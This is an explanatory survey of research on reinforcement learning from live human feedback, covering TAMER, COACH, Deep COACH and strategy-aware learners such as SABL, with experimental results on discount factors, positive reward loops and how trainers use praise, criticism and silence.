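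However, the 19 people had been teaching short-sighted agents, and trainers adapt to the agent they are teaching. So for the second experiment, Knox and Stone recruited people to teach long-sighted agents, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These trainers taught a robot frog called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move took 0.8 seconds.

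Kermitbot learned with VI-TAMER, an algorithm that combines TAMER with a standard planning method called value iteration. TAMER supplies the predicted feedback, Ĥ(s, a). The agent also keeps a value V for each square, which starts at 0, and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ × V(next square)

To plan, the agent uses a map of the maze that shows where each move leads. It updates its estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per move, and at each move it picks the action with the highest total predicted praise. With γ at 0, the agent is the same as TAMER. With γ near 1, its plan is close to the best possible one for collecting the praise it has learned to predict. If the agent does badly, the cause is therefore probably the objective of maximising praise, not weak planning.

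Forty-two trainers remained after Knox and Stone removed those who gave almost no feedback or whose records had other faults. They were split into five groups of seven to ten people, one for each discount factor. Training ended when Kermitbot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. The higher the factor, the fewer agents reached the water five times. The differences between factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 were statistically significant. The groups were too small to tell whether 0.7 was worse than 0.

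In each group, the agents that never found the water received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any agent that found it. Positive circuits explain this otherwise puzzling result. Some trainers seem to have worked out what was wrong. With a discount factor of 0, all trainers gave more praise than criticism, but with factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

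Knox and Stone then searched the reward models of all 42 trainers for positive circuits, and 35 of the models had at least one. Even among trainers who had mostly criticised, half had created one.

### What if reaching the goal doesn't end the praise?

A trainer who only criticises creates no positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn net positive reward. Every move earns negative reward, so the agent tries to end the episode as fast as it can. Knox and Stone didn't want to build all-negative reward into the algorithm, because the agent would also rush towards bad endings, such as a crash.

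They instead changed the maze from an episodic task to a continuing one. In an episodic task, reaching the water ends the attempt, and the agent ignores any praise it might earn in the next one. In a continuing task, the agent goes straight from the water back to the start and counts later praise as a result of its earlier actions.

In the example above, the agent can now repeat the five-step path for ever and earn +1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the path is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, against 5.76 for the loop, and it is worth more than the loop at every discount factor above 0 and below 1. If a generous trainer adds the same bonus to every signal, the value of all endless courses of action rises equally, so the best one doesn't change. In an episodic task, however, the same bonus favours courses of action that delay the ending.

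The third experiment repeated the maze as a continuing task with 107 trainers. Success was about equally common at all discount factors below 1, with the highest rate at 0.99. More praise now tended to go with better performance, as one would expect. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time people had successfully trained a long-sighted agent with live rewards. They had already reported the result in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013).

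A short-sighted agent can only learn which action the trainer approves of in each square, so the trainer has to teach it every move. A long-sighted agent might also learn where the goal is, so long sight could be useful even if short-sighted agents did about as well. Knox and Stone ran two tests on agents that had reached the water five times in training.

In the first test, the researchers started each agent from ten different squares off the usual route. Of the 19 agents with a factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. In the second, the researchers blocked the usual route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 found another way round, but only one of 14 agents with a factor of 0.9 did, one of 12 with a factor of 1, and none with a factor below 0.9.

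So about half of the most successful group could find a detour that their trainers hadn't had to teach. The first test is less clear than the second, because agents with different factors may have spent different amounts of time in the ten squares during training.

### Trouble with larger tasks

VI-TAMER can update every square because there are only 30. In larger tasks this is impossible, and most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent. For the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone built a version that considers possible 40-step routes from the agent's current square and updates only the squares on those routes. They kept the discount factor at 0.99.

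The trouble with praise returned, even in the continuing maze. The median agent first reached the water after 70 moves with VI-TAMER and after 250 with the new version. Knox and Stone think the starting values caused the delay. All squares start at 0, and because most feedback is positive, the squares near the agent soon have higher values. Distant squares stay at 0, so the agent keeps returning to places it knows and is slow to discover how much praise it would get near the water.

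Higher starting values would make the agent favor unfamiliar squares, but it would explore for a long time against its trainer's wishes and seem unable to learn.

The fifth experiment reused the 19 Mountain Car reward models, again with an algorithm that mostly updates nearby states. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 up. At 0.99, the car needed an average of 153 fewer steps per attempt. Performance still fell steadily as the factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9.

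In the last experiment, the maze also contained a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. Trainers in the episodic version therefore couldn't teach by criticism alone, since the agent could end the criticism sooner by jumping into the pit. Fifty-nine trainers took part. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best. In the episodic version, however, the agent that updated only nearby squares reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Knox and Stone suspect that it did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits, and so worse at optimising the wrong objective.

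They recommended short-sighted learning for practical use. The successes with a discount factor of 0.99 all came from a maze of 30 squares in which the agent had a complete map, and they did not work out how to get the same benefits in a complex task.

### Baking a cake with Sophie

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), offers some clues about why people give rewards that add up so badly. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

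Trainers could use the mouse to send any value from −1 to +1 at any time. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, with a discount factor of 0.75.

All but one of the trainers succeeded. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they expected her to learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react when it receives a negative number. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

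The trainers also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was empty on the shelf. Because an empty object on the shelf was not an achievement to reward, the researchers interpreted these rewards as hints to pick it up. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object Sophie had just used.

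The algorithm couldn't distinguish a hint from any other reward, so it credited the reward for the bowl to whatever Sophie had just done. Many trainers noticed that clicking on objects made no difference, and did so less as training went on. They still sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Some said they gave more feedback once they realised Sophie was learning from it.

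### Is praise an incentive or a message?

Sophie's trainers were evidently trying to communicate with her. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people generally use praise and criticism to communicate, and that learners do best to treat them as information about which actions are valuable. In their example, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A learner who wrote that way only to collect praise would stop when the praise stopped.

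The theory predicts that teachers who think of praise as an incentive will avoid positive circuits, or remove them when a learner starts to exploit them. Teachers would have no reason to do either if they think of praise as a message that an action was correct.

Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), using a grid of nine squares. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner, and its house was in the top right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were a garden the dog had to avoid. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) through scolding, nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats).

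In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 separate moves, covering every possible move from every square. Each move featured a different dog, so nobody was responding to a dog's progress. The researchers added up the average responses along a loop that follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden. The total was +1.20, so a dog that maximized reward would keep walking this loop and never go home.

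The researchers asked participants whether a dog would rather have two scoldings and three praises than nothing at all, in case they thought the scoldings would outweigh the praise. Thirty-two of the 39 said the dog would. In a later analysis that took these answers into account, Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one circuit that was positive by their own standards (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019).

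The 2019 article adds five experiments to the original two. In one, 40 people could give only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, and another 40 could give only verbal ones. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created positive circuits, so people don't seem to treat biscuits as incentives while treating praise as a message.

In two experiments, a single dog improved over several days, whatever the participant did. On the last day of the first, the dog walked the loop, and 24 of 37 people gave it a positive total, with an average of +0.67. In the second, the dog first behaved perfectly for seven days, and people praised it less as the days went by. When it then walked the loop, the average total was only 0.19, too close to zero to count as a positive circuit. This version gives weaker evidence, although people still praised individual steps along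 the path.

The strongest test used virtual dogs that really learned. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants spent ten game days training a dog controlled by one of six learning programs. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a message.

The second kind of program starts with a list of all 2,592 policies the teacher might have in mind. After each response, it raises the probability of the policies that would make that response likely and lowers the others. For example, suppose the dog can go up or right from the first square, and both seem equally likely to be correct at first. Suppose also that teachers praise a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. One "Good dog!" for going up raises the probability that up is correct from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. More praise would barely change the probability,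 so the program has no reason to go back for it.

In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the dog into the house when the program treated feedback as a message. The reward maximisers tended to stay outside and collect more praise. The task was not too hard for them, since in simulations all four learned it from a teacher who rewarded only the final step into the house and punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards.

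Participants with reward-maximising dogs did not cut back their praise for correct steps along the path, even when the dogs never made random moves, which should have made the exploitation easier to spot. The same was true when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet. Better optimisers did worse, as in Knox and Stone's maze with the pit. Programs that planned ahead using a map got home less often than those that learned by trial and error.

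Ho and colleagues conclude that people teach by communicating. Their experiments are strong evidence against the idea that teachers design incentives for a long-sighted learner, but are less decisive about what teachers have in mind instead. A short-sighted dog that repeats whatever earned praise last time would also learn from this feedback, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the two kinds of learner behave alike when the discount factor is 0. Participants might have pictured such a dog without thinking of their feedback as messages. Or they might have wanted to set good incentives and failed to see the loop, a mistake that reinforcement learning researchers also make.

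Some of the feedback fits neither theory. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house. They may have been teaching it to stay on the path as a first lesson. All the experiments used the same nine-square layout, and none described the learner as a robot.

Kermitbot's trainers knew they were teaching a robot, and they criticised it more when it was long-sighted, which suggests that people can adapt. But Knox and Stone counted all feedback, whereas Ho and colleagues looked at praise for correct steps. A robot that wanders gives its trainer more to criticise, so the share of criticism can rise even if the trainer still praises every good move.

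## Do people judge the action or the improvement?

TAMER assumes that a trainer has one fixed opinion of each action in each state. The programs in Ho and colleagues' experiments that treat praise as a message rest on a similar assumption, that the teacher praises any move that fits the policy they have in mind. Under both assumptions, the same move from the same square should get the same response, however the learner usually behaves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls such feedback policy-independent. Feedback is policy-dependent if trainers compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so they may reward a beginner for a step but scold an expert for the same step.

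Cobot's most active users gave less feedback as it learned what they liked, which hinted at policy dependence, but people also give less feedback when they are tired or bored. Fatigue does not turn praise into criticism, so in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for feedback that changed from positive to negative.

### One step by three dogs

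People on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, going left, then up, then to the goal. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Participants saw examples of all three behaviors and learned which one their dog had supposedly picked up in earlier training.

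Each participant watched a dog on three walks and rated every step with a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock, and it started in the middle, at "Do Nothing". The researchers scripted the first two walks so that the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, also scripted, the dog was alright for everyone, so all three groups rated the same first step of that walk after seeing the dog behave differently in the earlier ones.

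| First two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The first group's ratings differed from each of the other two groups' ratings (p < 0.01 for both). This contradicts the assumption that feedback is a fixed function of state and action, because such a function has only one value for that square and that move. A programmer could account for the difference by including the dog's history in the state, but the agent would then have to learn the trainer's feedback separately for each history.

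The difference between the groups is better established than the praise itself. The positive rating in the first group was significant only in a one-sided test (Z = 1.71); a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09. The mean is also far below the median, so some people must have strongly disliked the step even when the dog had previously behaved worse. Since participants knew whether their dog was supposed to be bad, alright or good, their ratings may reflect the label as well as the behaviour.

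### Why the advantage fits

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage, an action's value minus the average under the agent's current policy. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves perfectly in every other state. The advantage of each action then depends on the agent's habits:

| What the agent usually does | Average value | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
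|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Worst and best equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best nine times in ten, otherwise worst | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Always the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Praise for the best action shrinks from +10 to 0 as the agent adopts it. This lets the trainer gradually stop responding without having to declare that training is over. Larger improvements also receive more praise, so the agent learns most from them.

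A trainer gives the middle action +5 when the agent always does the worst action, and −5 once the agent always does the best one. Praise for partial progress guides the agent towards the best action even if it has never tried it. Skinner trained the Dalmatian the same way. MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts, whose branch of psychology underlies much animal training, recommend all three patterns.

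A TAMER agent can rank actions incorrectly if it mixes such feedback from different times, even though the advantages rank the actions correctly at any one moment. If its estimate for the middle action is still +5 from early training, and it more recently received +1 for the best action, it will choose the middle one.

The ratings in the dog experiment don't match the advantage exactly. An action the agent always takes has an advantage of 0, so people who had seen the alright dog all along should have rated the step about 0, and those who had seen the good dog should have rated it lower. Instead, the alright dog group gave the lower mean rating, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. Perhaps people judge an action partly by how far it falls short of what they want, or perhaps they were annoyed that the alright dog had ignored two rounds of criticism.

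The advantage is also hard for people to judge, because it assumes that the agent returns to its old behavior after the action. Someone who had only seen the bad dog walk straight ahead couldn't know what it would do one square to the left. If it would have walked through the green from there anyway, the step to the left wasted time. People who praised the step were probably assuming that the dog had changed its whole route.

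### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, θ. The critic estimates V, the return to expect from each state, and after every step it computes an error:

error = r + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)

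A positive error means the step went better than expected. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the error equals the advantage on average. So if people's feedback is like the advantage, the trainer can replace the critic.

The update comes from a standard result about ρ, the agent's expected return from the start:

gradient of ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Q is the action value, and d(s) gives more weight to states that the agent visits often and early.

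The formula adds up all the actions in a state, but the agent only takes one of them at a time. It also takes some actions more often than others, which would give them too many updates. COACH corrects for this by dividing by the action's probability, and uses the trainer's signal f in place of Q:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

where α is the step size.

The trainer's signal can be Q minus any amount that depends only on the state. Such an amount is the same for every action, and it cancels out because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1. The advantage is one such signal. If the signals have this form on average, and the agent visits states in the proportions the formula requires, COACH climbs the gradient until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

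In a simple case, the agent has a score for going left and a score for going right, and a softmax formula turns these into probabilities. If the scores are equal, both probabilities are 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, praise of +1 for going left raises its score by 0.025 and lowers the other by 0.025, so the probability of going left becomes 0.5125. If that probability is already 0.9, the same praise only raises it to 0.9009. Criticism has an equally small effect, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.8991.

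### Delays and eligibility traces

Real-time COACH adjusts for slow human reactions by matching each signal to the action the agent took a fixed number of steps earlier. It also uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that lets one signal affect several of them. At each step the agent updates the trace e, then the policy:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old actions fade from the trace. With λ at 0, only one action gets credit. With λ at 0.95 and 30 steps a second, an action gets about a fifth as much credit as one taken a second later. The agent can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses one with each signal.

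Before using a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a grid of 40 squares, with a program in place of the trainer. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times:

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward (goal or forbidden square) | learned well | could fail to learn | poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
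| Fixed praise for each correct action | failed, caught in positive circuits | learned well | learned almost as well |
| True advantages | mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | learned best |

COACH coped with more kinds of feedback than the other two, although the program giving the feedback calculated true advantages from the agent's policy, which no human trainer could do. The comparison may be unfair to TAMER. TAMER normally subtracts its prediction from each signal before updating the estimate, but the update rule printed for the simplified version omits this step. Unless that is a misprint, the simulation tested a rather different algorithm.

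### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to go forward or backward, turn in either direction, or do nothing. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, using signals of +1, +4 and −1. The robot matched each signal to the action it had chosen six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier.

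The trainer taught it five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder. Three were simple:

- follow the ball
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back off from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far

For the fourth, the robot had to travel back and forth between the two objects. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, did the same with the cylinder, and then set out both. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave a +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

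With COACH, the robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simple behaviours and tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones.

The researchers then built a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball by giving it many quick rewards that added up to a large signal. They also taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

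In TAMER, a positive reward can make an action less likely, because the robot learns from the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it predicted. Suppose it predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If it stays and receives a reward of 1, it lowers its prediction for staying, and a large enough update takes that prediction below 3, so the robot moves forward instead. In COACH, any positive signal makes the action it refers to more likely.

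The unlearning case is a weakness in TAMER, but the failure on the fifth behaviour is less informative. TAMER spread each signal over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, whereas the +4 button in COACH, which TAMER lacked, used a trace with λ at 0.9999. With that trace, an action taken two minutes before a press still got about 70% as much credit as the latest one, so one press credited nearly everything the robot had done since training began. The only trainer was also a researcher who understood the algorithm and chose training strategies that suited it.

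### How much does the proof cover?

The convergence proof assumes that the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average, apart from an amount that depends only on the state. The dog experiment shows only that the sign of people's feedback can change with the dog's past behaviour. Buttons for +1 and −1 discard most of the information about the size of the advantage.

The size of the feedback can matter when an agent can't tell two situations apart. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten an action improves matters by 1, and in the tenth it makes them worse by 20. On average the action does harm, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. But a trainer who presses +1 for every improvement and −1 for every setback gives the action an average of +0.8, so COACH would learn to take it.

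Eligibility traces add a further problem, because they credit each action with all the feedback that follows it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows this by rearranging the updates. In the original COACH, λ shrinks later feedback just as a discount factor would. This does no harm if the signals are true advantages, because later advantages average to zero under the current policy. But trainers usually praise more than they criticise, so with a long trace COACH would add up praise, as long-sighted agents do when they end up in positive circuits. Fixed praise for correct actions trapped Q-learning in such circuits in simulation, but COACH was run there with λ at 0, so the simulation did not test the effect of a long trace.

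Shah and colleagues mainly criticised COACH for ignoring the task's discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for rewards of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were 1. Their variant, E-COACH, keeps λ at 1 and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that E-COACH converges whether the trainer's feedback is the task's reward, the advantage, or a 1 for correct actions and a 0 for wrong ones.

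The proof for correct and wrong actions sums rewards of 1 over endless steps, so it suits a task that never ends. If reaching the goal ends the task, an agent can earn more by stepping back and forth, in another positive circuit, than by finishing.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The robot's designers had chosen its visual features by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from screen images. As in Deep TAMER, the trainer's signals adjust only two small layers after a frozen autoencoder.

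Deep COACH also stores feedback for reuse, in windows of up to 10 steps that each end with a signal from the trainer. At every step, the agent draws 16 windows at random, computes a trace for each, and updates the policy with their average. With λ at 0.35, the trace fades quickly, so an action two steps before the one the signal refers to gets about 12% as much credit.

This reuse is awkward for policy-dependent feedback because the trainer was judging an older policy. Deep COACH multiplies each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for how often the agent would now take the action, but it doesn't change the stored feedback. In the example with three actions, praise for the middle action still counts as praise after the agent has learned the best one.

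Arumugam and colleagues also needed the agent to respond visibly to criticism, because trainers give up if nothing changes. As the left-and-right example showed, a few signals can barely shift a strong habit. The researchers therefore added an entropy bonus, which pushes the action probabilities closer together. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, one or two signals can change what it does. Strictly, the theory requires the agent to choose at random according to the probabilities, but trainers found random mixtures of actions hard to judge.

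Two of the researchers trained the agent in a version of the game Minecraft that was slowed down to give them time to react. In the first task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals.

The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever feedback it received. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block consistently, but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. When walking around the room, it often stopped, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses, but nearly always recovered after a few more updates.

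The two trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, as the theory predicts. They also criticised far more than they praised, unlike most trainers in earlier studies. But they had designed the algorithm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how other people teach. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later work.

### Evidence since 2017

Reviews now treat policy-dependent feedback as established. For example, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) cites the 2017 study as having shown it. The evidence from more recent experiments is less settled.

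Ho and colleagues' dog experiments support both sides. People praised a perfectly behaved dog less over time, as expected if feedback follows the advantage, but they kept praising reward-maximising dogs for correct steps the dogs had learned long before.

The inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found are also ambiguous. If people were judging improvement, they should usually give the same behaviour lower scores later on. The examples show that scores vary, but not that they mostly fall.

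The best evidence for a fixed standard comes from *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-six people watched a robot play Set, a game in which the player must find three cards that fit together by certain rules, and scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers tried to predict each person's scores from only two facts about an attempt: how many of the three cards were correct, and how many of the four rules the cards satisfied. On average, these two facts explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, without any information about earlier attempts.

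People disagreed about what deserved credit. Nine gave significant weight only to the number of correct cards, seven only to the rules, and twenty to both. But each person's standard seems to have been fairly stable.

This doesn't rule out policy dependence. The robot usually got closer to the answer with each attempt, so a bonus for improvement would partly look like a higher score for a better attempt. The researchers had also told participants that the robot wouldn't change its behaviour during the session, and a scale from "very poor" to "excellent" encourages people to judge each attempt by itself. The design allows a more direct test, because the robot made equally good attempts at different points. On one board, its first attempt had two correct cards and one satisfied rule, while on another it reached the same result right after a worse attempt. If people reward improvement, they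 should have given a higher score to the attempt that followed a worse one.

Algorithm designers have to choose an interpretation in the meantime. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents EXPAND, which treats praise as a sign that an action is right whatever the agent's current policy is, so the agent can keep learning from old feedback. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) presents a method for detecting and correcting mistaken feedback. If trainers raise their standards, though, they may be correct to criticize an action they once praised, and a program that looks for mistakes would have to distinguish this criticism from mistaken feedback.

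## What should an agent conclude when the trainer says nothing?

In sparse teaching, the trainer is silent most of the time. A silent trainer may have looked away or may be tired of pressing keys, in which case the silence is not evidence about the action. But the trainer may also be satisfied and see no need to repeat the praise, or may dislike the action too mildly to criticise it.

TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent, which amounts to assuming the trainer isn't paying attention. COACH effectively skips it too, because it multiplies each update by the trainer's signal. Cobot instead counted silence as a reward of zero, and the effect of a zero depends on the rewards before it. Suppose an agent averages the rewards for each action. If an action earns one +1 and then nine silences, its average falls from 1 to 0.1, so the silences work like mild criticism. Nine silences after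 a −1 work like mild praise, because they raise the average from −1 to −0.1. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that an agent that receives a zero can't tell whether to keep the action, since zero is better than −1, or look for one that earns +1.

### Silent at errors or silent at successes

Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and do nothing after a wrong one, so the dog can learn from a missing treat. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people who teach agents follow similar strategies, and that the meaning of silence depends on the strategy. A reward-focused trainer usually praises correct actions and stays silent after errors, while a punishment-focused trainer criticises errors and stays silent after correct actions. A balanced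 trainer usually responds to both, and an inactive one rarely responds at all.

The researchers asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they decided when to end the training. Across two studies, 105 people completed 227 sessions. More than half the sessions (125) were reward-focused, so silence in them was a sign that the dog had gone the wrong way. Of the rest, 93 were balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive.

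This share is probably too high for the general public, because some of the volunteers came from dog-training forums. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, also gave the task to paid workers on Mechanical Turk. In their sessions with the dog, 85% were balanced and 14% reward-focused, and replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. But these workers earned a bonus if the agent learned at least 90% of the task, which may have encouraged them to give feedback on everything.

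### How silence becomes evidence

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action. The other two are the chance of withholding praise from an action that looks correct, μ⁺, and the chance of withholding criticism from one that looks wrong, μ⁻. The probability of silence is then:

after a correct action: (1 − ε) × μ⁺ + ε × μ⁻

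after a wrong action: ε × μ⁺ + (1 − ε) × μ⁻

In each line, one term covers trainers who judge the action correctly and the other covers those who misjudge it.

The SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) algorithm stores, for each situation, the probability that each action is the one the trainer wants. After every response, including silence, it multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that response if that action were correct. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The agent always takes the action most likely to be correct. If the trainer presses several keys, only the last one counts, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

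Suppose a rat appears and each of the four directions has a 25% chance of being correct. The dog runs up, and the trainer, who is reward-focused (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9, ε = 0.05), says nothing. If up is correct, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. The new weight for up is 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, and each of the other directions gets 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215. The weights add up to 0.68, so the probability of up drops to 0.035 ÷ 0.68, or about 5%, and each of the others rises to about 32%.

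With other strategies or responses, the probability that up is correct changes from 25% to:

| Response | Reward-focused trainer | Balanced trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Silence | 5% | 25% | 67% |
| Criticism | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The meaning of silence depends on the trainer's strategy, while praise and criticism mean the same thing under every strategy. With a reward-focused trainer, the dog could run in three directions, get no response each time, and conclude that the fourth had a 67% probability of being correct.

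The model can also allow for a trainer who sometimes looks away. If the reward-focused trainer misses half of all actions at random, silence becomes more likely after both correct and wrong actions. The probability that up is correct then falls only to 17%.

### Inferring the strategy

SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance, whereas I-SABL (the "I" stands for "inferring") estimates it during training. If the agent has already learned from praise which direction is correct for some rats, it can check how the trainer responded to correct and incorrect moves in those cases. If the trainer mostly stayed silent after incorrect moves, silence probably also means "wrong" for the rats the agent is still unsure about.

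The program starts with a random guess at the policy the trainer wants. It calculates how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the trainer's responses if the guess were right. Using those results, it gives every action in every situation a score:

score = α × (times praised − times criticised) + β × (times met with silence)

The actions with the highest scores form the next guess, and the program repeats the calculation until the guess stops changing. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is negative if silence tends to follow errors and positive if it tends to follow successes. For the reward-focused trainer in the example, if the program were certain of the strategy, α would be about 2.9 and β about −1.8, so one silence would count about 60% as much as one criticism.

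### Tests with people and with programs

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two simple agents that averaged rewards, one that ignored silence and one that counted it as zero. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% when the agent ignored silence and 19% when it counted silence as zero.

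Because SABL assumed a balanced trainer, it ignored silence too. Its advantage must therefore come from how it handled praise and criticism, and is not evidence for learning from silence. One difference is that SABL's estimate becomes more certain each time the trainer repeats a judgement, whereas an average stays at −1 whether the trainer has criticised an action once or five times.

The second study compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL, and 26 of its 43 participants finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two were about equally fast until the dog had learned three quarters of the task, which would be expected if I-SABL needs some praise before it can work out the trainer's strategy. Most of these participants were reward-focused, so the result shows how I-SABL performs with trainers whose strategy suits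 it.

Loftin and colleagues also counted how many signals the programs needed from simulated trainers. The task was a grid of 225 squares with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle that the trainer might want the agent to avoid, which made 192 possible policies. The table shows the average number of steps, and of explicit signals, before the program identified the right one:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, given the right strategy |
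|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 steps, 39 signals | 47 steps, 41 signals | the same as ignoring silence |
| Reward-focused | 69 steps, 54 signals | 153 steps, 71 signals | 65 steps, 51 signals |
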